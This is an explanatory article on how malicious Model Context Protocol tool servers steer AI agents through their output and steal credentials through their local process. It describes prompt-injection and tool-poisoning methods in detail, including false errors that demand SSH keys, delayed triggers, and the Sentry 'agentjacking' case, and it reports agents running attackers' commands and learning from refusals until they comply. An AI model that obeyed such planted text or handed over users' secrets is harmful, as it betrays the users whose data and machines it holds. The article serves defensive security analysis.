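# How malicious tool servers steer AI agents through their output and steal credentials through their process

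## What a tool server is and how its output reaches the model

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs other software to look up a fact or edit a file. A tool server ("server" for short) is a program that provides functions like these. It publishes a list of them, runs one when the agent calls it, and returns the result. Users often install servers whose authors they know nothing about.

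A malicious server author can do harm in two ways. The text that the server returns becomes part of what the model uses to choose its next action, so the author gains some influence over what the agent does. A server that runs on the user's own computer is also an ordinary program there, so it may be able to read tokens (secret strings, such as API keys, that prove identity to an online service) and send them out. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, call this a dual-channel threat. They point out that older kinds of malicious software packages do damage only by executing code, whereas a tool server both executes code and supplies text that a model reasons from.

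### Agents, hosts, clients and servers

Agents and servers usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before that, agent frameworks described and called functions in incompatible ways, so developers had to write a separate connector for each framework. MCP defines one message format, so any application that supports the standard can use the same server. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP is now the de facto standard for communication among AI services.

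The host is the application that the user opens, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. It runs the agent and holds the conversation. The server offers the tools. For each server, the host creates a component called a client, which talks only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the code editor Visual Studio Code, which creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server for local files. The model writes out a request, and the host sends it through the right client and brings back the answer, so the model never contacts a server directly.

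Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the history and passes on only what a call requires. These limits on what servers receive do little to restrict what they send to the model, because the host also gathers all their output in one place for the model to read.

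### Why so many people install them

Each server gives an agent a new ability, and adding one takes a minute. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives a typical example, a single command that adds a browser-automation server to a coding agent. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other usual method, in which the user copies a few lines from the server's documentation into the host's configuration file. The next time the host launches, it downloads and starts the server. Most hosts then start the server again at every launch without asking the user.

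Publishing a server is about as easy as installing one. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that anyone may register a server that follows the specification. Developers can post their servers on general code-sharing sites such as GitHub, and listing sites such as Smithery, MCP.so and Glama help users find them. Google, Oracle and Alibaba have released official servers, but Zhao and colleagues report that community developers had written the vast majority of the servers available in 2025, and that the listing sites had not yet established robust auditing.

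Counts of MCP servers and downloads are large and hard to compare. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found 24,135 unique servers on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 on 14 July, a net gain of about 195 a day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports just over 950 servers in Claude's own directory, which lists only servers that developers submit. The MCP project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems also fetch packages, and the project has an interest in a high figure, but even a small fraction of that figure would mean a great many installations. In *How are AI agents used?*, IT tools make up 90% of the downloads of server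 packages, and 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded in 2025.

### One ordinary call

Suppose a developer's program no longer compiles because a software library it depends on will not install. The developer asks a coding agent to fix the build. Some weeks earlier, the developer had added a third-party server that reports the current versions of software libraries. That was sensible because a model's own knowledge of version numbers stops at its training data. This routine case will serve as the running example.

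When the developer opened the coding assistant, the host read its configuration file and launched the server as a separate process. They now exchange messages over the process's standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this connection, the host should also restart the server if it exits unexpectedly. If the server were on someone else's machine, the host would not launch it and would instead send messages over HTTP to an address in the configuration.

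Next the client requests the server's tools with a `tools/list` message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the form of this and the later messages. The server replies with an entry for each tool, called the tool description, which contains a name, an explanation in ordinary language, and a list of the parameters the tool accepts. The example has one tool, which takes the name of a library and returns its latest version. The host typically combines the entries from all connected servers into a single list for the model, so the server author's words reach the model before it has called any tool. If the tools change later, the server can notify the client, which then usually fetches the new list.

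The model's context, which is all the text it has when it decides what to do next, now contains the developer's request, the error message from the build and the list of tools. From this context the model picks the version tool and fills in the name of the troublesome library. By design, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves this choice to the model rather than the developer. Its specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any call and that hosts show users the inputs before sending them, but both are a "should", which is weaker than a "must" in technical standards. A developer who gets such a prompt sees the library name that is about to be sent. The tool's output does not exist yet, so the approval cannot cover it.

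When the client sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code. The code may query the public package index, look in its own table or make up a number; the protocol can't ensure that it does what the description says. The server then returns the tool output, which usually contains text and may contain images, audio, links or structured data. If the call fails, the server can return an explanation marked as an error. This is also tool output, and clients should pass it to the model so that the model can correct its request and try again. A server may also reply that it needs more information, in which case the host can ask the user and repeat the call with the answer.

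A server's author may publish a schema that defines the output's fields and their types, and clients should check structured results against it. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but not a false version number in the correct format. Under the specification's security rules, servers *must* sanitize their output, while clients only *should* validate results before passing them to the model, so the stricter requirement falls on the server, which a hostile author controls.

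Last, the host adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it alongside everything else in its context and chooses the next action. In the example, the model writes the reported version into the project's list of required libraries, installs that version and runs the build again. If the build still fails, the loop continues with the server's answer still in the context.

Older accounts of MCP describe an opening handshake in which the client and server agreed on a protocol version. The release of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake, and each request now carries that information. Tool listings, calls and results follow the same pattern as before, so the older studies of attacks still apply to them.

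### Local and remote servers

The server in the example is local, which means the host starts it as a process on the developer's machine, under the developer's account. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the host reaches it over HTTP. With both kinds, the model reads a description, writes a call and gets text back, so the danger from tool output is the same.

The second danger comes from local servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the host unless the host confines it. The server can use those privileges even if the model never calls one of its tools. The principle that a server should not see the whole conversation does not prevent this, because it covers only the messages a host sends, not the files a process opens. A remote server has no such access. Its operator sees the arguments the model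 passes in a call and holds any token the user has granted it for its own service, but cannot access the user's disk. Some local servers mainly relay requests to a service that their developer runs elsewhere, but they still count as local because the relay runs on the user's machine.

In the August census, 43.6% of servers were available only as a package to install locally and 49.7% only as a remote service. Another 5.1% came in both forms, and the rest declared neither. So all of the listed servers could steer an agent through their output, but only about half could steal credentials through their process. In July, locally installed servers were still the larger group, at 50.4%. The census paper does not call this a trend because it has only two snapshots, taken 39 days apart. Its figures also count listed servers, which may differ a good deal from the servers people actually run.

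### The hostile author

Zhao et al. and Huang et al. use nearly the same threat model, or assumptions about who attacks and with what powers. The attacker writes the server and controls its code, tool descriptions, output, and installation instructions. The user asks for nothing harmful, the host works as its makers intended, and nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker cannot intercept other people's network traffic or alter the protocol, but doesn't need to, because a server that is built with the official development kit and fully follows the specification is enough to carry out the attack.

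The two groups differ over what counts as an attack. Huang and colleagues consider only system compromise, such as stolen data or unauthorized commands, and set misinformation aside, while Zhao and colleagues include disinformation among the attacks that tool output can carry. The broader scope is more useful for the version server, because its false answer would determine what the agent installs even if it contained no command.

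A server's author may be hostile from the start or may turn hostile after the server has gained users. Zhao and colleagues call the second case a "rug pull". Some installation instructions for local servers configure the host to fetch the latest version of the package at every launch, so a malicious update arrives the next time the developer opens the coding assistant. The operator of a remote server can simply change the program. The NSA paper warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its behaviour without a new request for approval. It cites a demonstration in which researchers built a server that presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The researchers used the malicious description to get the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate server.

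A buggy server is a different problem from a malicious one, though the damage may look similar. The NSA's examples include open-source MCP agents that passed unchecked parameters to simple tools, which let outsiders run commands. In a case like that, the attacker is a third party, and an honest author can fix the bug with an update. If the author is the attacker, an update may contain the attack, so the standard advice to keep software current is much less useful.

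An honest server can also pass on someone else's text, such as a web page with instructions planted in it for any agent that reads it. That text can influence the model just as a hostile server author's text can, but only the server's author can also run a program on the developer's machine.

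## How tool output can steer an agent

A server steers an agent by output when its author chooses what a tool returns so that the agent will do something the author wants and the user did not ask for. The text must arrive as the result of a call and change what the agent does next, whether that is another tool call, an edit to a file or a statement to the user. In the running example, the developer asked for a working build. The version server could return the correct version number followed by an instruction to run some further command, or it could return only the number of an old release with a known security flaw.

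Only the reply with the extra command is prompt injection, which means steering a model with instructions hidden in material it was meant to treat as data. The false version number contains no instruction. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, makes a similar distinction for attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. "Instructive" attacks inject a direct command to the grader, while "content" attacks shift its verdict by altering the material it grades. Maloyan pairs each class with its own countermeasure. Defenses against malicious tool output need the same separation, because a filter that looks for commands will not catch a false version number.

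### Poisoned descriptions, planted text and honest mistakes

Many early warnings about malicious servers concerned tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for placing instructions in these descriptions. The company's researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and hid instructions in its description for the model to read the user's server configuration file and a private login key, then pass both along in a spare parameter. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, did so. In a second experiment, the attack worked without the agent calling the poisoned tool. That tool's description contained a false rule about a separate, trusted email tool, and the agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient.

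The security company Trail of Bits, in *Jumping the line*, named the same weakness "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before the user has approved any call. Its example is a description of an invented operating system on which every command supposedly needs a certain prefix. The prefix actually gives everyone on the machine access to the files in the user's home directory. Its follow-up post, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, describes instructions that make the model send the whole conversation to the server when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The parameter list is also part of the description. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, a post from the security company CyberArk, reports that a suggestive parameter name alone made an agent in Cursor supply a private key, even though the explanatory text contained nothing malicious.

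A tool's description must be in place when the host lists the tools, so anyone who lists them can read it. A host can also store a fingerprint of the description to detect changes, as Invariant Labs recommends. The current version of the Model Context Protocol, from July 2026, partly supports this. A server's set of tools may change over time, but it must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. No such rule could apply to output, because a tool is useful only if it answers different calls differently.

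Unlike a tool's description, its output reaches the model only if the model calls the tool. An attacker can use the description to get that call. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the target agent and does not know what other tools it will have. The attacker refines a description on a substitute agent until that agent reliably picks the malicious tool over harmless competitors, then publishes the tool. The description can still read naturally because it only has to get the tool selected, and the attacker's code can do the harm afterwards. Test suites such as *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) therefore list poisoned descriptions separately from instructions in a tool's response that trigger further calls.

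Hostile text can also pass through a server whose author is honest. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) has test cases of both kinds. In one, a malicious tool for looking up medical research articles returns a fake error containing instructions. In another, the attacker has put instructions in a text file about the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and the agent follows them when it reads the file. In both cases, the agent looks up personal information and writes a phone number to a location that the attacker chose. A hostile server receives the arguments of every call and can tailor its answer to them, whereas someone who plants text in a file has to write it in advance. A user can stop a hostile server's attacks by removing it, but a planted file will still work through any other server that reads it.

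An ordinary wrong answer can do as much damage as a deliberate one. Suppose the version server's author keeps a copy of the package index to save time, and the copy is a month old. The agent may install a vulnerable library, but this isn't steering, because nobody chose the error for its effect. A single reply will not show the difference. Over many replies, a stale copy should produce errors across many kinds of libraries, and they should disappear when the copy is refreshed. A deliberate falsehood is more likely to appear where it benefits the author.

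### The kinds of attack

Zhao and colleagues list five kinds of attack through tool output. In one of these, a control-flow hijack, the output determines the agent's next action. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The flight tool books it and returns a confirmation, along with an instruction to use a hotel tool to reserve a particular hotel. The agent can book hotels even if the flight server can't. The programmer Simon Willison considers language models extremely vulnerable to such "confused deputy" attacks, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate permissions on the outsider's behalf.

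The same method can leak private data. A user asks for a memo, the memo tool saves it, and the tool's reply includes an instruction to email the memo's text to an outside address. The server already has the memo, because the model sent it as an argument, but the email helps an attacker whose server cannot send data out itself, because it leaves through the user's own mail tool. A malicious tool can also put other data it has read into its reply and have the agent send that out.

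A malicious tool can spread disinformation without the agent calling another tool. An investment advice tool may give sound analyses for months and then return one recommendation to buy a stock that its author wants to promote. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a claim does more harm coming through a model than it would on an obscure website, because users trust advanced models. They also describe an attack using a "resource", a piece of data that a server offers for the host or user to add to the conversation. The server returns a genuine system log with a false note appended, saying that the security problems in the log have already been resolved. If the user then asks whether anything is wrong, the model may say no. Zhao and colleagues classify this as instruction injection, although the note makes a false claim and gives no instruction.

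A malicious server can use the agent to phish the user. The version server might return a notice that the developer's account at the package index has expired, with a link to a fake login page. Models are generally trained not to write scam messages, but here the model only has to repeat one that looks like a routine notice. Under the definition, the agent's action is the message it writes to the user.

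The last kind is overload. When asked for one version number, the server returns the release history of every library in the index, and the client struggles to process it. Some hosts limit the damage. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* says that its coding agent, Claude Code, limits a tool response to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) by default. Overload is closer to sabotage than to steering, because a stalled agent has stopped doing what the user asked but hasn't started doing anything the attacker chose.

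### A calculator and a weather service

Kosman's post also demonstrates two tools that steer an agent by output alone. Both have clean descriptions and return a false error designed to obtain the user's SSH private key, which lets whoever holds it log in to other machines as that user.

The calculator adds two numbers and has a spare parameter for a text note. When the agent calls it to add 2 and 3, the server returns a message saying it cannot do the addition without the contents of the key file. The agent treats this as a missing input, reads the file through a different server that has legitimate access to files, and calls the calculator again with the key in the note. The calculator then returns 5. The server's author now has the key, even though the calculator's process never opened the file. A remote server could get the key in the same way if the agent had a file-reading tool.

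In the weather demonstration, the tool on the user's machine contains no hostile code. It sends a date to a weather service on the web and returns the response, so an expert who read every line of it would find only a weather lookup. The hostile code runs at the service. When a request contains only a date, the service replies that the caller must append the contents of the key file. The agent reads the file and resends the request with its contents, and the service returns a temperature, which in the demonstration was the same for every date. If the same person wrote the tool and runs the service, the attack comes from a hostile server author. If an honest developer wrote the tool and the service later turned hostile, the attack comes through third-party text, although the agent receives the same words in both cases.

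Kosman's demonstrations include screenshots of agents complying, which establish that the method can work. Kosman does not report the number of attempts or the success rate.

### Why a false error is effective

Legitimate tools fail in much the same way, and the protocol's designers want models to act on what the error contains. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal they have since adopted, explains why with the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The earlier rules were ambiguous, so a server could report the rejection in a form that only the client software received. The model would then send the same date again because it hadn't received the error. Cursor typically did this three times in a row. Under the new rules, the rejection goes to the model.

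Developers therefore learn to write error messages that tell the model what to do next. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for an official development kit, advises putting the recovery hint in the error text because the model has no other information to work from. In its example, when the model requests a note that does not exist, the note-reading tool returns a list of those that do, and the model picks one and retries. Anthropic likewise recommends specific, actionable corrections instead of bare error codes.

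Kosman's false errors have exactly this form: the call failed, an input is missing, and supplying it will fix the problem. Developers can't just train models to ignore such messages, because agents then couldn't recover from ordinary mistakes such as a mistyped date. The false error also makes the theft look like part of the user's request. An instruction to send a private key to a stranger has nothing to do with adding 2 and 3, but if the calculator appears to require the key, providing it looks like a step in the addition. Format checks don't help much either, because the development kit doesn't check the structured output of any result marked as an error. A tool that normally has to return a number can therefore return free text by marking its result as an error.

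The retry then looks normal because agents retry all the time. A log would show a call, an error, a file read, a second call and a correct answer. An agent that had got a date wrong would leave the same log, except for the file read. The user gets the right sum or a plausible temperature and has no reason to look further.

The attack still leaves traces for a user who checks. The second call's arguments contain the key, so an approval prompt ought to reveal it. But when Invariant Labs tested Cursor in April 2025, the approval dialog did not display the full input even in its extended view, and the key stayed hidden. Kosman suggests watching for unexpected tool calls immediately after an error, and argues that a model ought to recognize a demand for a login key as highly anomalous for most tools. That objection is fair, and it limits what the demonstrations show about more careful attackers,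 who would ask for something less conspicuous. A version server could plausibly request a project's package settings, which sometimes include a token.

A server can also withhold the false error until the tool is in real use, because its code runs on every call and can check the arguments, the date or the number of previous calls. A developer who tries the calculator a few times before adopting it may see only correct sums. In production, where Kosman notes that agents may handle thousands of calls a minute, nobody reads each exchange. Kosman argues that such a delay is possible but does not demonstrate it, at least for the weather service. The published code returns the demand for every request that contains only a date, and only the accompanying text suggests waiting for signs of production traffic. The delay would be trivial to program, though. Trail of Bits' "thank you" trigger achieves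 a similar delay with a tool description, but any reviewer can read that instruction in the tool list, whereas a remote service's reply is not on the user's machine until the service sends it.

### How an output affects later turns

Because each result stays in the context, one false result can affect many later decisions. Suppose the version server returns a version number and also falsely reports that the project's libraries have moved to a new download address. The agent uses that address to fix the build. An hour later, in the same conversation, the developer asks for a charting feature, and the agent fetches a charting library from the same address without calling the version server again. Even if the developer had removed the server by then, the false statement would still be in the conversation.

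Zhao and colleagues infer from how the agent loop works that a poisoned output can keep influencing a conversation long after it is first used. They also infer that a server can combine the output with an authoritative-looking name and distorted data so that each reinforces the others. Each of their trials began with a fresh conversation, so the trials did not measure how long the influence lasts or whether it fades as other text accumulates.

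Hosts cannot simply discard old results, because legitimate tools depend on them. MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, returns an identifier and relies on the model to include it in later calls. If the host deleted that result, the model would lose access to the cart. Starting a new conversation clears the context, but it does not undo what the agent wrote to disk. If the agent saved the false download address in the project's settings, it may read the address again at the start of the next conversation.

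### Hard cases

Good tools often include instructions in their output, so an instruction alone is not a reliable sign of harmful steering. Anthropic's guidance says developers who cut a long result short should "steer agents with helpful instructions", for example by suggesting several narrow searches instead of a broad one. Whether an instruction is harmful steering depends on its purpose. Suppose a flight-search tool ends its results with advice to call the booking tool. This is convenient if the user asked for a ticket, but if the user only wanted to compare prices, the same advice could lead the agent to buy a ticket the user never requested. The server's author was careless if they assumed that everyone searching wants to book, but steered the agent if they added the advice to sell tickets to people who were only looking. The author's purpose can't be determined from the wording, and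 the server may not have the user's request either, since it receives only the arguments of the call.

Whether an advertisement in tool output steers the agent depends on what the agent does with it. A weather result may include a line, marked as sponsored, that recommends an umbrella shop. If the agent ignores the line or shows it to the user as an advertisement, the line is only a nuisance and the agent still does what the user asked. If the agent drops the label and recommends the shop as its own advice, or orders an umbrella, it is following the advertiser's wishes instead of the user's, and the definition applies even if the motive is commercial. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a server that retrieves investment recommendations from Morningstar, a financial research firm, and inserts stocks that Morningstar never mentioned. This case is easier to classify than an honest advertisement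 phrased to appeal to a model, because the server also forges the recommendations.

A true but selective answer is harder still to detect. Zhao and colleagues count selective omission as a form of distorted output. Suppose the developer asks which charting library to use, and the server returns three good ones, all maintained by companies that pay the server's author, but omits the free one that most people choose. Checking each statement against an independent source would turn up no error. Well-made tools also leave things out, and Anthropic advises developers to return only the information most useful to the agent. The omission counts as steering if the server's author intended it to lead the user to a choice they would not otherwise have made. To establish that, someone would have to compare the server's answers with a fuller list over many requests, or learn who was paying the author.

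## Why agents treat tool output as fact

A model can treat a tool's output as an order and do what the text says, or treat it as true and use its claims to work out how to do what the user asked. People who write about agents often call both of these "trust", but an agent could refuse every order from a tool and still accept whatever the tool reports, so false output could mislead it.

A developer can tell an agent not to follow instructions that appear in tool results, but can't sensibly tell it to disregard the information in them, because the agent called the tool to get that information.

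### Steering without an instruction

In the running example, suppose the newest release of the library is 4.9, and release 4.5 has a flaw that the server's author knows how to exploit. The agent asks for the latest version, and the server returns "4.5". The developer wants a working build with the current release, so the agent installs 4.5, which appears to be current. The goal came from the developer, but the server's author decided which software will run on the developer's machine by supplying only a number.

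The agent tests its work by rerunning the build, but this does not reveal the problem because a release with a security flaw usually compiles as well as any other. The build would fail if the release did not exist or was too old for the rest of the project, so a careful attacker would avoid such releases.

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent's behaviour as harmful if its answer deviates from the correct one, as when a user asks for an asset's price and a malicious server makes it 10% too low. A user who sold to a private buyer at that price would lose a tenth of the asset's value. Some servers already let agents make transactions from a user's cryptocurrency wallet, so an agent could complete such a sale itself.

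Song and colleagues' experiment based on this example worked differently. Their tool looked up the price of ETH, a cryptocurrency, and its description instructed the model to multiply the result by 0.9 and give the user the lower figure. To justify the cut, the description claimed that it would keep users from losing money through misjudgment and that the user had accepted 10% "slippage", the gap a trader tolerates between the expected price and the price obtained. The experiment therefore tested whether models follow instructions in a tool description, not whether they accept a false price as true.

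An attacker could leave out the instruction and have the server's code do the multiplication. The server would return only the result, so the true price would never enter the model's context, and anyone who inspected the tool's description would find an ordinary price lookup. The model would also have less to object to than in the experiment, where it had to carry out the deception itself. Models would probably accept the false price at least as often as they obeyed the instruction, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

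### The steps of the argument

The version number and the price both fit one argument:

1. An agent calls a tool because it lacks some information.
2. It therefore often cannot check the answer.
3. The answer becomes a premise of the agent's next action.
4. The server's author writes the answer.

If all four statements hold, the server's author can choose a premise of the agent's action, which gives less power than choosing the action. The version server's author can determine which release the agent installs because the agent asked about releases, but a version number will not make the agent send an email. The author could put an order to send the email in the tool output, but the model might refuse or someone might notice the order. A false claim about the task itself can influence more of the agent's actions than a false version number can, as with the false error messages that made a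 private key look like a missing input.

Agents call tools both to get information and to act, for instance to book a flight. Even when the agent is booking a flight, it depends on the tool to learn whether the booking succeeded. The clearer exceptions to this dependence are questions that the model could answer alone. For example, a model that uses a calculator to add 2 and 3 can reject an answer of 6, but it had little need of the calculator.

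### Whether the agent can check the answer

An agent can sometimes check an answer against a second source. For example, a coding agent with command-line access can query the public package index and compare the result with the server's. This would expose the false "4.5", and the extra query is a minor inconvenience compared with installing a vulnerable library.

The check works only if the two sources are independent. Two version servers that copy the same tampered list will agree. If the server's reply also gives the address of a website that confirms the version number, the server's author may control that website too. The agent must also know which source to prefer if they disagree. For library versions it should prefer the package index, but an agent that knows this could have checked the index instead of using the server.

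Agents can't easily check some answers against a second source. Only the airline and its partners hold the record of a flight booking, and some figures may be available only in a paid database. Hosts don't usually check the output either. Zhao and colleagues describe a common design in which hosts put return values straight into the model's context without filtering or validating them. They also point out that neither the host nor the model normally sees the code behind a tool, so neither can tell whether the server looked a number up or invented it.

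The model can also compare an answer with its training data, but this rules out only some lies. If 4.2 was the newest release when the training data ended, an answer of 3.8 is suspect because the data includes later releases. An answer of 4.5 conflicts with nothing in the data, so the server's author can still pick any release that came out after the model's training. A false price can also pass if it is plausible. The price of a cryptocurrency can move by 10% in a few days, so a figure that is 10% too low looks normal, whereas a price of three dollars for one ETH would look absurd.

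A conflict with the model's memory does not prove that the server is wrong, either. The library's maintainers may have withdrawn every release after 3.8 because of a defect, or restarted the version numbering. A model that always relied on its memory would reject correct updates as well as false ones. It is better for the model to check a second source before acting on a surprising answer.

### Training models to rank what they read

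Another objection is that an agent need not treat a tool's answer as a premise for its actions, because AI companies can train models to give tool output less weight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has rules of this sort. Every message has a role, such as system, developer, user, assistant or tool, and the role determines how much authority the message's instructions have. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its system messages, instructions from developers who build products on its models, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that the context can override.

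Tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and text that a user quotes all have "No Authority". The model should ignore an instruction in a tool's output unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to that output. A user might do this by asking the agent to follow the setup steps in a manual that a tool retrieves.

OpenAI also reports that models became more robust to prompt injection in tool outputs when trained on tasks that required them to prioritize instructions by how much they should trust the source. The protection is incomplete, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

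Even a model that followed these rules perfectly could install the wrong library. The output "4.5" contains no instruction for the model to rank lower. The only instruction is the developer's request to fix the build, which has the proper authority, and the agent carries it out using a false fact. OpenAI describes its ranking, the "chain of command", as a framework for deciding which instructions should apply. The *Model Spec* does tell models to ignore tool outputs that have no delegated authority, but in a passage about finding the instructions that apply. If models also ignored the facts in tool outputs, tools would be useless. Designs that separate data from instructions in software, without relying on training, have the same gap because a version number is data.

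An AI company could also train models to treat claims with more care. A model might learn to track where each claim came from, so that the agent tells the developer that 4.5 is the latest release "according to the version server". OpenAI encourages some of this care in its *Model Spec*. It lists expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects among the ways to limit damage from factual errors, and it asks models to take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

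A caveat helps if the developer reads it before installation. An agent that works unattended must install some version or stop, and few people would keep using an agent that stopped at every unconfirmed fact. Song and colleagues describe a "trust paradox" in which models complete tasks effectively because they trust tool outputs, but struggle to detect malicious intent in tool descriptions. Training a model to doubt its tools would therefore reduce the usefulness that led people to connect them. That loss is easier to justify for a few consequential actions, such as installing software or moving money, than for every lookup.

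### What a signature proves

Digital signatures may restrict a server's author less than they appear to. Song and colleagues propose mandatory signatures on tool descriptions and code, as part of a defence against servers that turn malicious after users have installed them. To sign a text, the author uses a secret key to compute a value from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.

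Signatures do help against impostors. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious server named "official-paypal-server" that competes with PayPal's real one, "paypal-mcp-server". A model that sees both names may mistake the impostor for the real server and start using it. A host that accepted only servers with PayPal's signature would reject the impostor regardless of its name.

If the author is the attacker, the signature only confirms that the false output came from the attacker. The version server's author can sign its description, its code and even each answer, and the false "4.5" will pass every check. Signed answers could still help investigators. If a server had returned the same vulnerable release to thousands of developers, its author could not plausibly claim that someone else had tampered with the replies. But this evidence would come too late for the developers who had installed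 the library.

A signature may also identify the wrong party. When a server passes on someone else's text, its signature shows only that the text came through that server.

### Agentjacking

In June 2026, Tenet Security publicized an attack of this kind, which it called "agentjacking". Strangers' text reached coding agents through a non-malicious server belonging to Sentry, the error-monitoring service. The Hacker News (2026) described the attack's steps.

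Websites that use Sentry contain a public key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that lets the site's code submit error reports. Anyone can find the key in the site's code and use it to submit reports, but not to read them. An attacker copies the key and reports an error that never happened. The attacker puts a command under the heading "Resolution" and formats the report to look identical to Sentry's own template when Sentry's MCP server returns it to an agent. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent retrieves the false report and runs the command on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges. The command could expose cloud keys, code repository logins and other secrets.

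The attack relies on both kinds of trust. The agent believes that an error occurred and that Sentry recommends this remedy. It then treats the remedy as an order, which looks legitimate because of those false beliefs. The developer's request adds to the confusion, because a developer who asks an agent to fix the issues in Sentry might well want it to use Sentry's advice. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent would have to decide whether the request had delegated authority to that advice.

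Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on widely used coding agents, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among them. OpenAI makes Codex, so OpenAI's ranking of tool messages did not reliably prevent the attack. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations whose public keys would have let an attacker submit false reports.

It is unclear what the 85% success rate is a percentage of. The Hacker News describes tests against more than 100 organizations, while Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the false error reports. One organization may run many agents, so these are different counts. The rate could also refer to individual false reports. Tenet specializes in security for autonomous AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking”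 Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Sentry acknowledged the problem, which supports the mechanism but not the success rate. It declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", but added a filter that blocks one specific string of text.

Tenet also reported that agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Neither The Next Web nor Infosecurity Magazine gives a separate success rate for those runs, so the instruction may have reduced the number of successes. But the instruction works only if the agent can tell which data is untrusted, and the attacker had formatted the false report to look like Sentry's own text.

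A coding agent can check an error report as a developer would, by opening the file it mentions and trying to reproduce the crash. Tenet's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a real crash produced the report is therefore too strong. The tests are better evidence that agents did not check than that they could not. An attacker could also prepare for such a check, because much of a website's code is public. The attacker could find a genuine bug, report it accurately and lie only about the fix.

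In August, SecurityWeek reported a follow-up by Tenet in which the false remedy passed through a second AI system, Sentry's own agent Seer. Seer read the planted report and presented the attacker's fix as its own proposal. The coding agent trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. A signature would not have helped, because the proposal really did come from Sentry's system. Tenet also used one AI agent to devise an attack on another. The target refused several versions, but each refusal revealed what wording it would accept, and it eventually complied. This laboratory test, run with two separate sessions, shows that an attacker can learn from refusals, but it did not measure how often the method would work elsewhere.

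The same route could carry a false fact with no command in it. A planted report could describe a real crash and falsely add that it began with release 4.6 of a library and does not occur in 4.5. An agent asked to fix the issue might reasonably go back to 4.5, which has a security flaw. Sentry's filter would have no command to block, and a rule against following instructions in tool output would not apply. The developer would see the agent change a version number, which is a normal way to fix a bug. Tenet's 85% does not measure how often this would succeed, because the reports in its test contained a command.

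## What the server's process can read and send

A malicious local server runs with the user's privileges, so it can steal tokens without involving the model. An attacker with this access has a process foothold, or beachhead.

In Kosman's demonstrations, the theft worked only if a false error led the agent to fetch a private key and hand it over. The version server's author can instead write a few lines of code that run in the server's process and open the key file directly. The model isn't involved, so its training can't prevent the theft, and the host has no tool call to show the developer for approval.

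### What the process can reach

Operating systems mostly grant access to files by user account, not by program, so on a developer's machine the version server can usually read the private keys for logging in to other computers, the files where cloud services' command-line programs keep their tokens, and every project's settings files, which often include database passwords. It can also change those files.

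Another source of tokens is environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often put tokens in them to keep secrets out of source code. A program normally inherits the variables of whatever launched it, so a server may receive tokens that the developer set for something else. A host can pass on only a short list of variables instead, but on Linux the server can usually still read the variables of the same user's other processes.

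Under an ordinary account, the process can't open files that require administrator rights, and a private key locked with a passphrase is of little use without the passphrase. On a Mac, the user gets a prompt before a program opens certain folders, and may get another before the system's password store releases an entry to an unfamiliar program. But developers want their command-line tools to log in without interrupting them, so many of their most useful tokens are stored in plain files.

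The process sends the data out over a network connection. Home and office firewalls typically block unrequested incoming connections but allow most outgoing traffic (egress). A developer who noticed the connection might not be suspicious, because the version server has to go online to consult the package index. The stolen data doesn't travel through the channel that carries the server's replies, so it never enters the model's context or the host's record of the conversation.

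### When the code runs

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the server that carries them. The configuration, the start-up code and the code behind each tool can all do harm without steering the model, and they take effect at different times.

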